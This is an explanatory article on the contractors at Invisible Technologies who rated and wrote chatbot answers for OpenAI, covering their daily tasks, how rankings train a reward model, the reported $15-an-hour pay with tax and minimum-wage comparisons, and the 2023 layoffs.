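# OpenAI's contractors at Invisible Technologies and the 2023 NBC News report on $15-an-hour AI trainers

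## How OpenAI came to rely on Invisible's contractors

Invisible Technologies is a San Francisco vendor that supplies workers and finished digital work to other businesses. In 2022 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked it for people who could write, grade and correct a model's answers. These people are contractors rather than OpenAI employees, and their job title at Invisible is "advanced AI data trainer".

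Much of what the public knows about this workforce comes from three news reports of 2023. On 27 January, *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*, by Albergotti and Matsakis for the news site Semafor, reported a hiring drive of about 1,000 people. On 22 April, Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors who were training the language* covered layoffs at Invisible and described the trainers' daily routine. In May, NBC News reported on pay. Everything here about the NBC article comes from other outlets' coverage, including that of The Internet Patrol, a small website, which gave the rate as $15 an hour or more, without benefits.

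### Why a chatbot needs human trainers

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text from the internet. This makes it good at continuing text, which is a different skill from answering questions. On a web page, a question may be followed by another question or a wrong answer, and the model is trained to predict the likely continuation, whether or not it is helpful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on a model called InstructGPT, described this mismatch and a way to reduce it with human labor.

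Such work is called data labeling, which means adding human judgments or descriptions to examples so that a model can learn from them. OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who did two kinds of labeling. They wrote examples of good answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts (the instructions or questions that a user types), and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate these demonstrations. The contractors also ranked different answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second system, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.

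The last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people have rated as better. The model answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000, and the reward model scored the answers, so people did not have to rate each one. The training then adjusted the model to produce answers that scored higher. OpenAI could then repeat the process with new rankings of the improved model's answers, which would require more work from labelers.

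The small team's work had a large effect. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The judges were largely the people who had supplied the training data, so they may have favoured InstructGPT, but a separate group of labelers who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate.

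Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned mostly the preferences of the labelers and of OpenAI's own researchers, not "human values" in some broader sense. The choice of labelers therefore affects the product. A contractor who cannot tell a correct chemistry answer from a fluent wrong one may reward the wrong one, and the reward model will then learn the error.

### Invisible before and after 2022

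Francis Pedraza founded Invisible in 2015. In its first years, before it trained chatbots, the company sold outsourcing supported by software. The software broke a client's process into small steps and automated what it could, and remote workers did the rest. *Control Freak*, a Forbes profile (Martin, 2025), lists screening résumés and rewriting product descriptions among the early jobs. Few clients wanted the service. By early 2020, Invisible had lost four of its cofounders and had gone back to its existing investors for more money.

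The pandemic rescued Invisible. In March 2020 the delivery company DoorDash needed help entering restaurant menus and prices, but lockdowns had closed the outsourcing offices that normally did such work. Invisible had no offices and its staff worked remotely, so it could take the job. In Pioneers of AI's *The start-up fixing AI's errors*, a 2025 podcast interview, Pedraza said the company then sold similar services to Uber, Grubhub and other delivery firms. By the time OpenAI called, Invisible had some practice in running a remote workforce for large clients, which is presumably part of what made it useful.

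Neither company has published the date of their first contract. Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (2024) puts OpenAI's approach in the spring of 2022, Pedraza said "early 2022" on the podcast, and Martin places the call two years after DoorDash's, which comes to about March 2022. The three accounts roughly agree, but they probably all come from Pedraza, and they date a conversation rather than the signing of a contract. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' request for comment. The approach came months before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

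Pedraza consistently said in interviews that an early version of ChatGPT hallucinated, meaning it stated false things as if they were true, and that OpenAI was looking for a partner to provide RLHF. The InstructGPT results make this plausible, since RLHF had roughly halved invented information on some tasks but left plenty of it.

### Who decides what

OpenAI sets the tasks and pays Invisible, which recruits and manages the trainers. The trainers do the work as contractors and are not employees of either company.

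OpenAI's Human Data Team works with the trainers. A person familiar with the process told Reuters that OpenAI's researchers devise experiments with goals such as reducing hallucinations or improving a model's writing style, and run dozens at a time with trainers from Invisible and other vendors. The experiments use either OpenAI's software or the vendor's. This description dates from 2024, so the details may have been different in early 2023.

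Invisible finds people who fit a client's experiment. If the client wants a model to improve at Swedish history or financial modeling, Invisible looks for workers with relevant degrees, and the client doesn't have to manage hundreds of individuals. Pedraza told Pioneers of AI that about half of the people the company hires come through referrals. For rarer skills, it writes to places such as university physics departments and includes a rate card showing what a trainer might earn. He said 366,000 people applied in the year before the interview and Invisible hired perhaps 1,000. With so many applicants, whatever it paid, the company had little trouble replacing workers.

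When Invisible laid off 31 contractors in March 2023, its vice president of operations, Kamron Palizban, told staff that OpenAI wanted fewer of them, according to a recording obtained by Business Insider. Invisible chose whom to lay off, using its own measures of their performance. Both companies also checked the quality of the work. One contractor told Business Insider that trainers' finished tasks went to OpenAI and to quality checkers at Invisible.

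Less is known about pay than about any other part of the arrangement. Reuters reported in 2024 that Invisible paid its contractors up to $40 an hour, depending on where they lived and how complex the work was. The amount OpenAI pays Invisible for each of those hours is not public, and neither is their contract, so outsiders cannot work out what share of OpenAI's money reaches the trainers or whether OpenAI has any say over their hourly rate. Trainers are not free to disclose these details either. Business Insider's source had signed a non-disclosure agreement and so spoke anonymously.

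When the podcast's host, Rana el Kaliouby, raised worries about job security and low pay, Pedraza answered that Invisible had focused on hiring in "states that are pro gig work, pro contractor, pro employer". He also argued that jobs with corporate benefits and a pension plan were disappearing anyway, and that responsible employers should be able to "hire and transition as needed". This flexibility is useful to a vendor whose client can change how many workers it wants, but the contractors bear the risk of those changes.

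### Semafor's report of January 2023

Semafor's story is the earliest of the three and the only one that estimates the total number of contractors. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had brought on roughly 1,000 remote contractors over the previous six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% of them did data labeling, which Albergotti and Matsakis described as creating large sets of images, audio clips and other information for training. The other 40% were programmers, who produced examples to teach OpenAI's models software engineering. OpenAI declined to comment on its hiring.

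OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently put the company's headcount at 375, a figure that did not appear to include contractors. By these numbers, OpenAI had taken on between two and three contractors for each employee. The ratio is rough because the 1,000 contractors were hired over six months. Some may have left by January, and OpenAI may also have had contractors who started earlier.

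Most of the story is about the programmers. OpenAI already had a product called Codex, which turns plain-language requests into code, and had trained its models on code from GitHub, a repository site that Microsoft owns. The new work seemed to add people's explanations of how they reached a solution, which the GitHub code lacked. A software developer in South America told Semafor about a five-hour unpaid coding test for OpenAI. The developer was given a coding problem and had to explain in written English how they would approach it, then provide the solution. If they found a bug, they had to describe the problem and how to correct it, not just fix it. These answers were demonstrations in the sense used above, and the developer guessed that OpenAI wanted a record of step-by-step thinking.

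This is good evidence of what OpenAI was testing for, but weaker evidence of the hired programmers' daily work, since OpenAI had neither hired nor rejected the developer when the story came out.

Semafor's story does not mention Invisible. It says that OpenAI "hired" the contractors, but its one example of a job advertisement, a Spanish-language listing for a Python developer, came from an outsourcing agency it did not name, so at least some of the hiring went through vendors. Three months later, Business Insider reported the link to Invisible, citing internal messages showing that "hundreds" of its contractors worked on OpenAI's models. It presented the March layoffs as a reversal of the growth that Semafor had found. It also described all of the nearly 1,000 contractors in Semafor's story as data labelers, although some were programmers.

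How many of the contractors hired in late 2022 came through Invisible is unknown, and the closest published figure is "hundreds." Semafor's count of 1,000 may include workers from other vendors OpenAI used, such as Scale AI, a larger competitor of Invisible. Pedraza told Reuters that more than 1,000 of Invisible's contract workers served OpenAI alone, but that was in September 2024, after a long period of growth.

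The Semafor and Business Insider stories also mention workers in Kenya employed by Sama, another San Francisco firm. They labeled violent, hateful and sexually abusive material so that OpenAI could filter it out. Sama ended that partnership in February 2022, shortly before OpenAI approached Invisible. No source connects the two events, though the timing suggests a link. Pedraza's account of a client worried about false answers points to a different need.

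### Invisible by 2026

The OpenAI work changed Invisible's business. The company went on to win contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, and Martin reports that its revenue rose from $3 million in 2020 to $134 million in 2024. Bloomberg's *Scale AI Rival Invisible Technologies Valued at Over $2 Billion* (2025) reported that Invisible was raising $100 million in September 2025, and still identified the company by its role in training OpenAI's model. By the end of that year, Invisible had reached $200 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, according to 20VC's *Matt Fitzpatrick* (2025), an interview with the chief executive who took over that January.

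Under Fitzpatrick, the company has shifted partly towards software for ordinary businesses. In *Invisible Technologies raises $100M to make AI work in the enterprise*, Fitzpatrick (2025) promised to keep training models while applying the same methods to companies' own data. The training business has also moved towards specialists. In March 2026, Invisible Technologies (2026) announced an agreement to buy WeCP, a maker of technical assessments founded in India, to test experts more rigorously before they train a model. Invisible still lists demonstrations and RLHF comparisons among its services, alongside newer products such as simulated environments in which a model learns by trial and error.

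Whether OpenAI is still a client is uncertain. In a blurb for a 2025 industry event, Invisible Technologies named OpenAI first among the companies whose models it trained. The WeCP announcement lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division AWS and Cohere instead, and in September 2026 OpenAI's logo was also absent from the client list on *We train the world's leading AI models*, Invisible's page advertising its training services. The contract could have ended, or OpenAI could equally prefer not to appear in a vendor's advertising, which would fit its silence when Reuters and Business Insider asked about the relationship.

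## What the trainers did in a working day

The fullest public description of a trainer's shift comes from an Invisible contractor who spoke anonymously to Business Insider for *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023). The outlet verified the contractor's identity and employment, and the contractor showed it how the rating scale worked. The story also cites internal Slack messages and a meeting recording, but these don't cover the daily routine. The description is therefore one worker's account of early 2023, and other teams may have worked differently.

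### One task from start to finish

The trainer started a shift by opening an internal work browser and checking the team's task list. One task read "Have a conversation about a random topic with browsing disabled". With browsing disabled, the model couldn't look things up on the web and had to answer from what it had learned in training. The trainer typed a query, and the model generated four responses.

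For each response, the trainer used a drop-down menu to select the types of error it contained, such as factual inaccuracies, spelling, grammar or harassment. The trainer then rated the response from one to seven, with seven meaning "basically perfect". Business Insider described this as ranking the severity of the errors, but the number was a grade for the answer.

Finally, the trainer wrote an example of a perfect response, submitted the task to OpenAI and Invisible's quality checkers, and moved on to the next one. Factual questions could take a while because the trainer had to check four answers before writing their own.

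The contractor did not say how many tasks made up a day, but Invisible Technologies' case study *Launching a leading LLM 6 months faster* provides a rough figure. It reports that 487 workers completed more than 5,000 tasks a day for an unnamed chatbot developer, which is about ten tasks each, or roughly 45 minutes per task in an eight-hour day. The client may not have been OpenAI, and the tasks may have been longer or shorter than the one described here.

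Some trainers specialized in the models' coding or creative writing, and others in training them to stop saying certain things. The basic routine is also common at other vendors. For a later video, Business Insider spoke to more than 60 AI contractors around the world, most of them at a competing platform called Outlier. These contractors rated responses, wrote new ones and flagged harmful content.

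### Reading users' conversations

The contractor said that one of the trainers' most basic duties was also to review conversations between the AI and its users. They looked for messages that were potentially illegal, private or offensive, or full of errors.

OpenAI confirms part of this on its help page *What is ChatGPT?*, where it tells users that it reviews conversations to improve its systems and to check that the content complies with its policies. It does not say who reviews them, so the one worker's account is the only source for the role of Invisible's contractors. Users can stop OpenAI from training on their new conversations, but the page does not specify whether this also stops people from reading them.

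It is not known what OpenAI did with the flagged messages. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from the training prompts so the models would not learn customers' details. The trainers' flags could have served the same purpose, although trainers had to read a private message to flag it.

### The job as Invisible advertised it

Invisible Technologies' undated job advertisement, *Advanced AI Data Trainer*, lists the duties as training, evaluating and testing the model.

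- **Training** was to take up "the bulk of your time". Trainers would write examples of ideal conversations, playing both the user and the AI, and collect sources for the model to learn from.
- **Evaluating** meant judging whether the model was safe, accurate and beneficial. Trainers would check the facts in an answer and also whether the model had interpreted them correctly.
- **Testing** meant trying to "break" the model by provoking mistakes. Trainers would document what went wrong and could recommend changes to the training methods, both to Invisible and to the client.

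The contractor described a single task that combined grading four responses with writing one, whereas trainers in the advertisement mostly write whole conversations. The contractor did not mention deliberately trying to break the model, a duty Invisible expected to add as the project grew.

Invisible did not name the client in the advertisement but referred to a "partner" whose mission was to develop AI that is "safe, accurate, and beneficial to humanity", which resembles OpenAI's stated mission. The job title also matches the one in the Slack messages about OpenAI's trainers. Another parallel is that OpenAI (2022) wrote, when announcing ChatGPT, that trainers had played both sides of conversations with suggestions from a model. OpenAI is therefore the most likely client, but Invisible went on to work for several AI developers and could have used the same text to recruit for any of them.

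### How this work can train a model

OpenAI has not published how it used the ratings and answers from Invisible's trainers. It has published its method for InstructGPT, and said it trained ChatGPT the same way, with slight differences in data collection. The InstructGPT labelers came from Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, not from Invisible. Their work is an example of how a developer can use such data, but it does not show what OpenAI did with the Invisible trainers' submissions.

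The trainer's ideal answer is a demonstration, so it can be used for supervised fine-tuning, the step in InstructGPT's training where the model is trained to imitate such answers. The demonstrations that InstructGPT's labelers wrote for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 65 English words.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said that demonstrations can mislead a model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the trainer knows. For example, if a trainer knows the population of a small town and includes it in an answer, a model that never learned the figure may learn to state a number whether or not it knows one.

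Rankings serve to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible across all the prompts. For a single prompt, the loss is:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

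The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer in a pair that the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here, it turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler would prefer the first answer.
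- $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.
- $K$ is the number of answers the labeler ranked, which form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.
- $\sum$ adds up the results for all those pairs, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average.

The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the labeler's choice, and large when it gives a high probability to the other answer.

In an invented example, a trainer ranks four answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A is correct and clear, B is well written but contains a factual error, C drifts off the subject, and D insults the user. The trainer ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst. With $K = 4$ answers, the ranking gives $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$ pairwise comparisons. A partly trained reward model gives A a score of 1, B 2, C 0 and D −1, so it wrongly scores B above A.

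| Trainer's preference | Difference in scores | Probability the model gives to that preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| A over C | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A over D | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B over C | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B over D | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| C over D | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |

The average loss is 0.37, and more than half of the total comes from the one pair the model ranks incorrectly. Training therefore raises A's score relative to B's. If the two answers swapped scores, the average would fall to 0.21.

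The six comparisons overlap, since each answer appears in three of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fit the training examples too closely and performed worse on new ones. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computing power because each answer had to go through the model only once.

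The Invisible trainers' ratings could have produced the same kind of data. Rating four responses 7, 5, 4 and 2 gives six comparisons, while rating them 6, 6, 4 and 2 gives only five because two responses tie. But OpenAI also used ratings to evaluate the finished InstructGPT models. It asked labelers to grade the overall quality of each answer from one to seven and to answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up information or gave harmful advice. The contractor's menu and scale look much like this form. OpenAI may have used the Invisible ratings to train a reward model, to measure its own progress, or both.

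Training a model on comparisons can give it the habits of the people who made them. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and OpenAI usually had one person judge each comparison to save money. OpenAI partly blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

### Secrecy, hours and supervision

Business Insider reported that its source was under a non-disclosure agreement, but did not say whether every trainer had to sign one. OpenAI did not name a vendor when it described ChatGPT's trainers, and applicants could not tell from Invisible's advertisement whose model they would be training.

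The advertisement sought people "ideally" available during the working day in the US Eastern or Pacific time zones, although it invited applicants from anywhere in the world. One copy listed the job in Shah Alam, Malaysia, where a nine-to-five day in New York runs from ten at night until six in the morning in winter. That copy also required 40 hours a week and said that anyone looking for part-time work should not apply. Handshake's *Advanced AI Data Trainer*, a version of the same advertisement on a job site for students, omits the 40-hour requirement. Another undated advertisement, Invisible Technologies' *AI Data Trainer*, asked for 20 to 40 hours, depending on the volume of work.

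New trainers had to qualify. In the recorded staff meeting of March 2023, Grace Matelich, a partner and operations manager at Invisible, said that some people still being onboarded had not "hit their bar for certification". The requirements are not public, but OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT gives an idea of what such a test can involve. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on the first two exercises and an average grade of six out of seven on the third.

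Certified trainers still had their work graded. Matelich said the performance measures behind the layoffs included "quality" and "throughput". The two can conflict, since a trainer who checks every fact will finish fewer tasks. Invisible told applicants in its *AI Data Trainer* advertisement to work to a "defined grading rubric or risk replacement". Its case study reports accuracy of nearly 95% and says Invisible could move teams to new work within hours, giving the client's researchers "entire units of manual trainers to toggle at will".

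While Invisible's trainers were at work, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), which said that reviewers followed the company's written guidelines when they rated answers. Some guidelines were specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and others were broad, such as avoiding positions on controversial topics. OpenAI held weekly meetings to answer reviewers' questions, but it did not say whether Invisible's trainers attended or got their guidance through Invisible's managers.

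The evidence for closer surveillance is weaker because it rests on one anonymous review, *Slave Wages & Invasive Tracking* (2024), on the employer-rating site Glassdoor. The reviewer, whose title was given as advanced AI data trainer, wrote that Invisible used tracking software called Hubstaff and required webcams to be on at all times. The review did not name the client and was written a year after the 2023 news reports. The reviewer also complained of having to use a personal computer, and Invisible's *AI Data Trainer* advertisement did require applicants to have their own.

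## What $15 an hour meant

NBC News' story, published in early May 2023, included interviews with two contractors who trained OpenAI's models, Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, Missouri, and Jatin Kumar of Texas. This account comes from retellings by the technology site TechSpot, Techzine (*OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour*), and the Pakistani broadcaster Geo News (*$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power*, 2023).

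Savreux, who was 34, had made fast-food sandwiches, worked as a custodian, hauled junk and done sound work for live theatre before becoming an AI trainer. TechSpot quoted his pay as "$15 per hour and up" and reported that it had helped him out of homelessness. He thought the work mattered, saying that "without labelers, you have no ChatGPT". Kumar, a computer science graduate, valued the chance to watch generative AI develop and help make it more useful. TechSpot gave no pay rate for Kumar.

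The jobs came without benefits, which in the United States usually means no health insurance, paid leave or retirement plan.

Neither TechSpot nor Techzine mentions Invisible. Savreux and Kumar may have worked through Invisible, through another vendor or directly for OpenAI, so their pay is not direct evidence of what Invisible paid.

### How the figure spread

"And up" makes $15 the bottom of a range. Techzine kept that meaning in its headline, with "as little as $15", but then wrote that the Kansas City contractor made $15 an hour. The Geo News headline called the workers "$15/hour contractors". TechSpot strayed furthest from the original meaning, reporting in its opening paragraph that more than a thousand contract workers earned $15 an hour without benefits, although it quoted the "and up" further down.

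The figure of a thousand contractors appears to come from Semafor's January count. That story gave no pay rates and covered a different group, hired abroad and including many programmers. NBC's two interviewees lived in the United States. A programmer in South America could have earned more or less than a trainer in Missouri.

Two interviews can show that some trainers started at about $15 an hour, but not that a thousand people earned that rate. That would take payroll records or a survey of the workforce, and TechSpot cited neither.

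### Invisible's advertised rates

Invisible's own job advertisements are a better guide to its pay. Three of them state an hourly rate.

| Advertised job | Hourly rate | Weekly hours | Intended applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Data Trainer | $15–$20 | 40 | Strong writers, including new graduates and career changers |
| Expert AI Data Trainer | $20–$30 | Not stated | People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics |
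| AI Data Trainer | $5 | 20–40 | College students who are native English speakers |

The first range starts at $15, the figure in the NBC story. Invisible Technologies offered it to "top applicants anywhere in the world" and described it as starting pay for an entry-level job, with room to advance into senior training or project management. So $15 is a believable starting rate for a general trainer at Invisible, whichever company Savreux worked for.

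Expertise raised pay less than one might expect. Invisible Technologies' *Expert AI Data Trainer Mathematics* listed a master's degree or doctorate, plus experience in research, teaching or programming, as preferred qualifications. The lowest rate for these specialists equaled the highest starting rate for a generalist.

Invisible Technologies presented the $5 job as a summer internship that could become a full-time job, open to applicants worldwide but with US working hours. A company profile under the advertisement lists $2.6 million in total funding, which suggests an early date, but job sites often don't update these profiles. None of the three advertisements has a date or names the client. Invisible may have raised its pay from $5 to $15 as the work became more demanding, or it may have paid different rates for different projects at the same time.

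Earnings can also differ from the advertised rate. A trainer whose project runs short of tasks may work fewer hours than advertised, and one who gets a raise will earn more per hour. Reuters' figure of up to $40 an hour in 2024 shows that some of Invisible's contractors earned well above the entry rate, but Reuters did not report how many.

### What $15 comes to in a year

Someone who works 40 hours a week for 52 weeks at $15 an hour earns $31,200:

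$15 × 40 × 52 = $31,200

A trainer working 40 hours a week at $15 an hour could make about $31,200 a year at most. Two weeks of unpaid holiday or illness would reduce that to $30,000. At 20 hours a week, the fewest hours in the $5 advertisement, a trainer paid $15 an hour would make $15,600 in a full year.

Taxes take a larger share from an independent contractor than from an employee. In the United States, a payroll tax funds Social Security, the public pension system, and Medicare, which is health insurance mainly for older people. An employee pays 7.65% of wages and the employer pays another 7.65%. Independent contractors have no employer to pay the second half, so they pay both as self-employment tax. The rate is 15.3%, and it applies to 92.35% of net earnings. For a contractor with no business expenses, the tax is:

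$31,200 × 0.9235 × 0.153 = $4,408

An employee with the same gross pay would owe $2,387, so the contractor pays about $2,020 more, or 97 cents an hour. After self-employment tax, the contractor has $26,792 left, or $12.88 an hour, before income tax. An employee would need to earn about $13.95 an hour to keep the same amount after payroll tax. The real gap is slightly smaller because contractors can deduct half of the self-employment tax from their taxable income. The calculation applies only to trainers who were independent contractors under US tax law. TechSpot and Techzine call the workers contractors but don't give their tax status.

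How this pay compared with the minimum wage varied by state. The table below compares the $15 rate and the $13.95 employee equivalent with minimum wages on 1 July 2023. The minimum wages come from the State of Hawaii Data Book's *Minimum Wage, by State and for the District of Columbia*, which reproduces US Department of Labor figures.

| State | Minimum wage, July 2023 | $15 compared with the minimum | $13.95 compared with the minimum |
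|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | $12.00 | $3.00 more | $1.95 more |
| Texas | $7.25 | $7.75 more | $6.70 more |
| California | $15.50 | $0.50 less | $1.55 less |

In Savreux's state, $15 was 25% above the minimum wage, and in Kumar's it was more than double. Techzine was right that the rate was little more than the minimum wage in some states, and in a few it was no higher. The Congressional Research Service's *State Minimum Wages* (2023) lists minimums of at least $15 that year in California, Connecticut, Massachusetts, Washington and the District of Columbia. After the adjustment for self-employment tax, the trainers' rate also fell below the minimums in New York ($14.20) and New Jersey ($14.13).

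Minimum wage laws do not cover independent contractors. A company could therefore offer a contractor in California $15 an hour, or even the $5 in Invisible's other advertisement, without breaking those laws, provided the worker was not legally an employee.

Missouri's minimum wage has since risen to $15.00, according to the July 2026 version of the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Minimum Wage Laws*. Most employers there can no longer pay an employee less than the rate Savreux quoted in 2023.

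### Pay outside the United States

Techzine compared the $15 with the roughly $2 an hour that workers in Africa had earned on an earlier OpenAI project. That figure came from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation into Sama, the vendor whose workers in Kenya labeled abusive text for OpenAI. Its evidence on pay is much stronger than anything in the coverage of NBC's story, because Perrigo interviewed four Sama employees and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

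About three dozen people worked on the project. Most were in the most junior role, which paid a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit. After tax, they earned at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. Senior labelers who checked the others' work could take home up to $2 an hour. Sama disputed this range and said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top.

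The Kenyan figures are take-home pay, the $15 is pay before tax, and prices are lower in Nairobi than in Kansas City, so the two are not directly comparable. Savreux's rate was above the minimum wage in Missouri. In Nairobi, the minimum wage for a receptionist at the time was $1.52 an hour, and by the workers' account most of the labelers took home less than that. The Kenyan workers were also reading far worse material, and all four who spoke to Perrigo said it had scarred them. But the labelers lost income when Sama canceled the contracts, because most moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus and others lost their jobs.

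The Sama contracts also show what OpenAI paid the vendor, which is still secret in Invisible's case. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, between six and nine times what the labelers took home. Sama said this had to cover its infrastructure as well as salaries and benefits for the labelers, quality analysts and team leaders. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for managing the workers' pay. That fee was less than the $15 an hour a general trainer at Invisible could expect to start on, so Invisible must have charged its clients considerably more than Sama did, unless it was losing money on the work.

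The South American developer described to Albergotti and Matsakis an unpaid five-hour coding test, which would have paid $75 at $15 an hour. Employers in many fields ask applicants to complete unpaid tests, though five hours is long.

Invisible has also paid by the task. Bisma Farooq, a freelance journalist in India, told the Reuters Institute in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* that she took a job there because journalism alone did not cover her bills. She removed identifying details from images, labeled data and flagged incorrect language in Urdu and English. Her pay depended on how many tasks she finished, and she had to compete with other workers for them. Under such a system, workers earn less when tasks are difficult or unavailable.

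Farooq gave no figures but said her journalism usually paid better, and she stopped taking tasks. The client is also unknown, and the work sounds different from the conversations OpenAI's trainers had with chatbots. Two of the other journalists in the article, who worked on AI for Meta and xAI, earned more from that work than from journalism.

### Pay since 2023

Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers about jobs such as rating search results and training chatbots. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, also gives a median wage of $15 an hour, based on 137 answers. The median week had only 29 paid hours, which gives annual earnings of $22,620, or $8,580 less than the full-time sum above at the same hourly rate.

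Independent contractors in the survey had a higher median of $20.50, but only 21 of them gave a usable figure. Part-time employees had the lowest median, $14.60. Only 23% of all respondents had health insurance through their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and medical care.

The survey also shows how an hourly rate can overstate earnings. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for this time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting would earn $11.76 an hour overall. In addition, 53% said they received nothing for the time they spent qualifying for jobs, so the South American developer's experience with unpaid tests was not unusual in the industry.

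One respondent, Kirn Gill II, lived in Missouri, like Savreux. Gill rated Google search results for a vendor called Telus and earned $14 an hour, 25 cents above the state minimum at the time. When the minimum rose to $15, Gill expected Telus to stop employing people in Missouri rather than pay it.

Such work helped Savreux escape homelessness, but 22% of respondents in the survey said they had been homeless at some point because they could not afford housing. The published result does not show whether they were doing data work at the time.

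AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Many respondents worked on Google's products. None of the 28 vendors they named was Invisible, though a tenth of respondents did not say who employed them. The survey is therefore useful evidence about the US industry in 2025, but only indirect evidence about the people who trained ChatGPT in 2023.

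Generalist work elsewhere paid a little more. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California who joined Scale AI's platform Outlier in 2024, told Nieman Lab that most projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. Like Savreux, she was positive about the job, and she called the income "incredibly helpful".

Specialists on OpenAI's newer projects earn far more. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that more than 100 former investment bankers were writing prompts and building financial models for OpenAI at $150 an hour. The project, code-named Mercury, was meant to automate work that junior bankers do.

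A larger project, Stagecraft, uses the vendor Handshake AI, which grew out of the job site Handshake. *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming*, a beSpacific extract of a Business Insider report, describes how freelancers create realistic tasks from their own occupations, including agriculture, music composition and commercial flying. According to Digital Today, Business Insider published the report on 1 April 2026. One contractor said the project paid at least $50 an hour and had employed about 3,000 to 4,000 people. As with NBC's story, the pay rate comes from one worker and does not establish what the others earned.

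A high rate also doesn't guarantee payment. Five contractors who had worked on OpenAI projects told Business Insider that Handshake suspended their accounts without warning, and four said they had not been paid for work they had done. Briefly's summary of the article, *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*, adds that Handshake told one contractor that they had broken at least one of its rules, which covered things like discrepancies in a worker's stated credentials.

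Rates rose from $15 an hour to $50 and above mostly because different people now do the work. AI developers now pay for professional knowledge that a general trainer in 2023 did not need, so the higher rates are weak evidence that a generalist would earn more today.

Invisible's rates have risen too, but they are low for the industry. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which AITraining.jobs compiles from vendors' public job boards, listed Invisible's median advertised rate on 4 December 2026 as $37 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. That is above the $20 to $30 in Invisible's older advertisement for specialists, but the median for such roles across all vendors on the site was $90.

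## Layoffs and insecure work

By 16 March 2023, Invisible had laid off 31 of the contractors who trained OpenAI's models, Business Insider reported in April. Semafor's January story had covered only the earlier hiring.

The evidence for the layoffs is good. The number of layoffs comes from the internal Slack messages, and managers explained the cuts in the recorded staff meeting. But Business Insider did not quote anyone it identified as laid off, and neither OpenAI nor Invisible responded to its requests for comment.

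If the "hundreds" of trainers then working with OpenAI means 200 to 999 people, Invisible cut between 3% and 16% of them that month.

### Why Invisible cut 31 people

Palizban, Invisible's vice president of operations, said OpenAI wanted fewer contractors because its business needs were changing. Many of those who lost their jobs had worked on projects that did not give OpenAI a high enough return. Business Insider did not report which projects or how OpenAI measured the return. OpenAI was probably not short of money, since Microsoft had invested $10 billion in it two months earlier and it was still hiring its own staff.

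Matelich, the operations manager, said Invisible had chosen the 31 because some had scored poorly on quality and throughput and others were new recruits who had not passed certification.

Invisible needed fewer trainers because of OpenAI's decision, and it used performance measures to choose which ones to let go. A trainer with a low score might have kept the job if OpenAI had wanted as many people as before.

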